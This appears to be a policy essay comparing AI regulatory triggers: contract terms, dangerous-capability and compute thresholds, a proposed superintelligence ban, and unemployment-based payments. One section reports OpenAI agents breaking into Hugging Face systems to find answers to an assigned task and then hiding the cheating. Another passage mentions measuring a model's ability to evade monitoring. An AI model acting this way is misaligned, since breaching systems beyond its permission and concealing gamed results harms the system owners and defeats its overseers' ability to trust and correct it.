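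Profit also depends on many things besides technology. Suppose a model brings in $60 billion a year and costs $50 billion a year to develop and run. It would take ten years to earn $100 billion in profit. If cheaper computing cut the annual cost to $30 billion, it would take a little over three years, even though the model had not improved.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Whether AGI had been reached now mattered less to their contract, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 either way. But Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel could stop a premature declaration, but the announcement did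 not say what standard the panel would apply, or what would happen if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it.

The current terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April, avoid the question by replacing a judgement about AI with dates and sums that an accountant can check. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Its vagueness may not be the reason, since The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud.

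Dates work well for dividing revenue but much less well for setting safety rules, because a rule that tightened security in 2030 would come too late for a model that could shut down a hospital in 2027.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Several AI developers have committed to act when a model gains a particular ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or nuclear weapons. Developers can test for this by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10% succeed without it and 35% with it, the model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points. The developer should decide beforehand how large an increase is too much.

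OpenAI's 2025 framework has two such levels. A "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI said its December test on a simulated company network supported that rating. OpenAI released both models, so the rating did not amount to a ban.

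These thresholds were easier to apply when models were worse. A developer could show that a model failed a fairly easy test and conclude that it was nowhere near dangerous. Once models pass the easy tests, developers can no longer use them to rule out danger, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, so this uncertainty is likely to grow. Developers also write their own thresholds and can change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its list of rated risks.

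### Computing power as a substitute

Lawmakers often measure AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue condition spares small firms the cost of these heavier duties, but it would also spare a start-up with a dangerous model and no sales. A federal bill, S. 2938, uses the same compute threshold, although CongressDocket notes that Congress could approve a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy.

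On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count includes reinforcement learning, and that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Anthropic could therefore still be subject to SB 53 because of its largest models, but a law that relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone would miss models that were among the best in the world when they were released.

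The problem gets worse with time because algorithms become more efficient, by a factor of about six each year according to Ho and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To still cover that ability after two years, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by a factor of 36, which would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. Compute is more promising as a limit on a laboratory's total research, because experiments need it whatever the size of the final model. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

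OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Laboratories would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it.

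Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. He would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of work on its successors that AI does.

### A ban on "precursors"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, relies on capability much more broadly. According to the sponsors' summary, the act defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already meet this definition, since GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval's tasks from 44 occupations.

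The bill also prohibits any system that has even one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

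The sponsors want to pause advanced AI development anyway, so for them it is not much of an objection that today's models are covered. The vagueness of the test is a bigger problem. It sets no number for "greatly accelerate," and the best evidence about acceleration is secret. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of it.

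A regulator could require the evidence by law, but it would still have to decide what the evidence meant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on AI's share of research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the laboratory uses its compute. It also promises outside evaluators access to internal data. Figures like these could eventually support a rule with a numerical threshold.

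### Rules that wait for economic effects

Rules based on economic impact require someone to detect an effect, but not to test a model. The simplest ones only collect information. Since 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining, and on vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. The vacancies matter because payroll records show that employers have mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them.

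Such reports depend on what employers say about their own motives. Some may use AI as an excuse, as Mihov suspects, while others may blame weak sales to avoid bad publicity. S. 2938 raises a similar difficulty. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's "adverse AI incidents" include major harm to labour markets, loss of control and threats to infrastructure. Someone would have to set a numerical threshold for "major" and show that AI caused the harm.

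Programmes tied to the unemployment rate pay out regardless of why it rose. America's Extended Benefits programme gives up to 13 more weeks of payments when a state's unemployment is high enough. Under one optional rule, the state's three-month average unemployment rate must be at least 6.5%, and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to everyone when the three-month average of the national rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year.

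We can use Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 to check whether these rules would respond to AI. The table treats the whole country as one state.

| Scenario for 2030 | Unemployment | Extended Benefits at 6.5%? | Sahm's payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3.9% | No | No |
| Substantial | 4.6% | No | Probably not |
| Extreme | 11.9% | Yes | Yes |

In the substantial scenario, AI adds 0.8 percentage points to unemployment, nearly all of it after 2027. Spread evenly over three years, the increase would be less than 0.3 points a year, too slow to trigger a rule designed to detect recessions. Workers' share of national income falls, but national income grows enough that workers as a group earn about 1% more than they would have without AI. National averages are therefore a poor way to find the people who need help, who are the ones who lose their jobs.

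New graduates who have never been hired could receive no benefits even if the rules did respond, because unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job.

### The cost of each mistake

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best example of a rule missing a danger because it required harm first. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke in to find answers to an assigned task and tried to hide their cheating. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 was already in force but did not cover the incident. The law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A rule based on productivity or jobs would also have missed the break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that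 by August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it strengthened.

The clearest case of acting too early on capability came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little damage. Following Geoffrey Hinton's advice on radiologists would have been a worse mistake. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places.

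Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the harm and on whether acting early would prevent it. Let *p* be the probability of the danger, *q* the chance that a restriction prevents it, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the cost of restricting. Restriction is worthwhile on average if

p × q × L > C

Suppose delaying a model would cost $20 billion and the possible loss is $2 trillion. If the delay were certain to prevent the loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss was above 1%. If the delay had only a one-in-ten chance of working, perhaps because another country would build the same model, that probability would have to exceed 10%. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about restricting it.

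Supporters of limits would usually rather restrict too much than too little. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They would exempt narrow safety research and product development, partly so that companies could still use their remaining compute to make AI safer. An overly broad definition does much less harm in a scheme like theirs, which limits spending, than in a bill that imposes prison sentences.

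Governments can prepare help for displaced workers before they know whether they will need it. They can write the rules for wage insurance or retraining now, based on what AI can do, and start payments when particular occupations or towns lose jobs. If the losses never come, the preparation will have cost little. Advice to abandon a profession is much harder to reverse, since training a radiologist takes more than ten years.

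### Resilience or limits on development

Kapoor and colleagues think both kinds of rule neglect the part of the problem outside the laboratory. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on keeping these models from people who would misuse them. They want a range of defences centred on resilience, the most neglected of them. A hospital that can restore its records from backups within a day is better protected whichever model an attacker uses, even if nobody noticed that model passing a threshold.

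They also want institutions to reform themselves instead of just holding AI back. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when the goal becomes preserving the status quo. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They are surprised that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that capability will determine everything, and therefore focus on slowing AI down.

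Kapoor and colleagues' premise that institutions change slowly gives the people who want limits a good reply, because it implies that hospitals, courts and water companies will also be slow to build their defences. A programme that needs ten years is little help if recursive self-improvement is one year away. Sanders and Casar's bill is also meant to prevent AI from disempowering humanity, which might leave no working institutions to recover.

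In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 7 December that would limit the share of compute going to AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Under the bill, the state could eventually limit capabilities directly. He says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks the risk of a badly run law is worth taking because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

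The strength of this reply depends partly on evidence about AI research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep repeating the test in which experts rejected AI agents' research papers. If new models start to pass, the case for limits will become much stronger, perhaps before economic statistics show any effect.

Limits also have to be enforceable. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls to stop other countries from building what America bans. backslashN worries that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, which assumes that dangerous models need them. If a leading model needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Limits would then delay dangerous models for less time than their supporters hope, and more of the protection would have to come from the defences that Kapoor and colleagues want to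 build.
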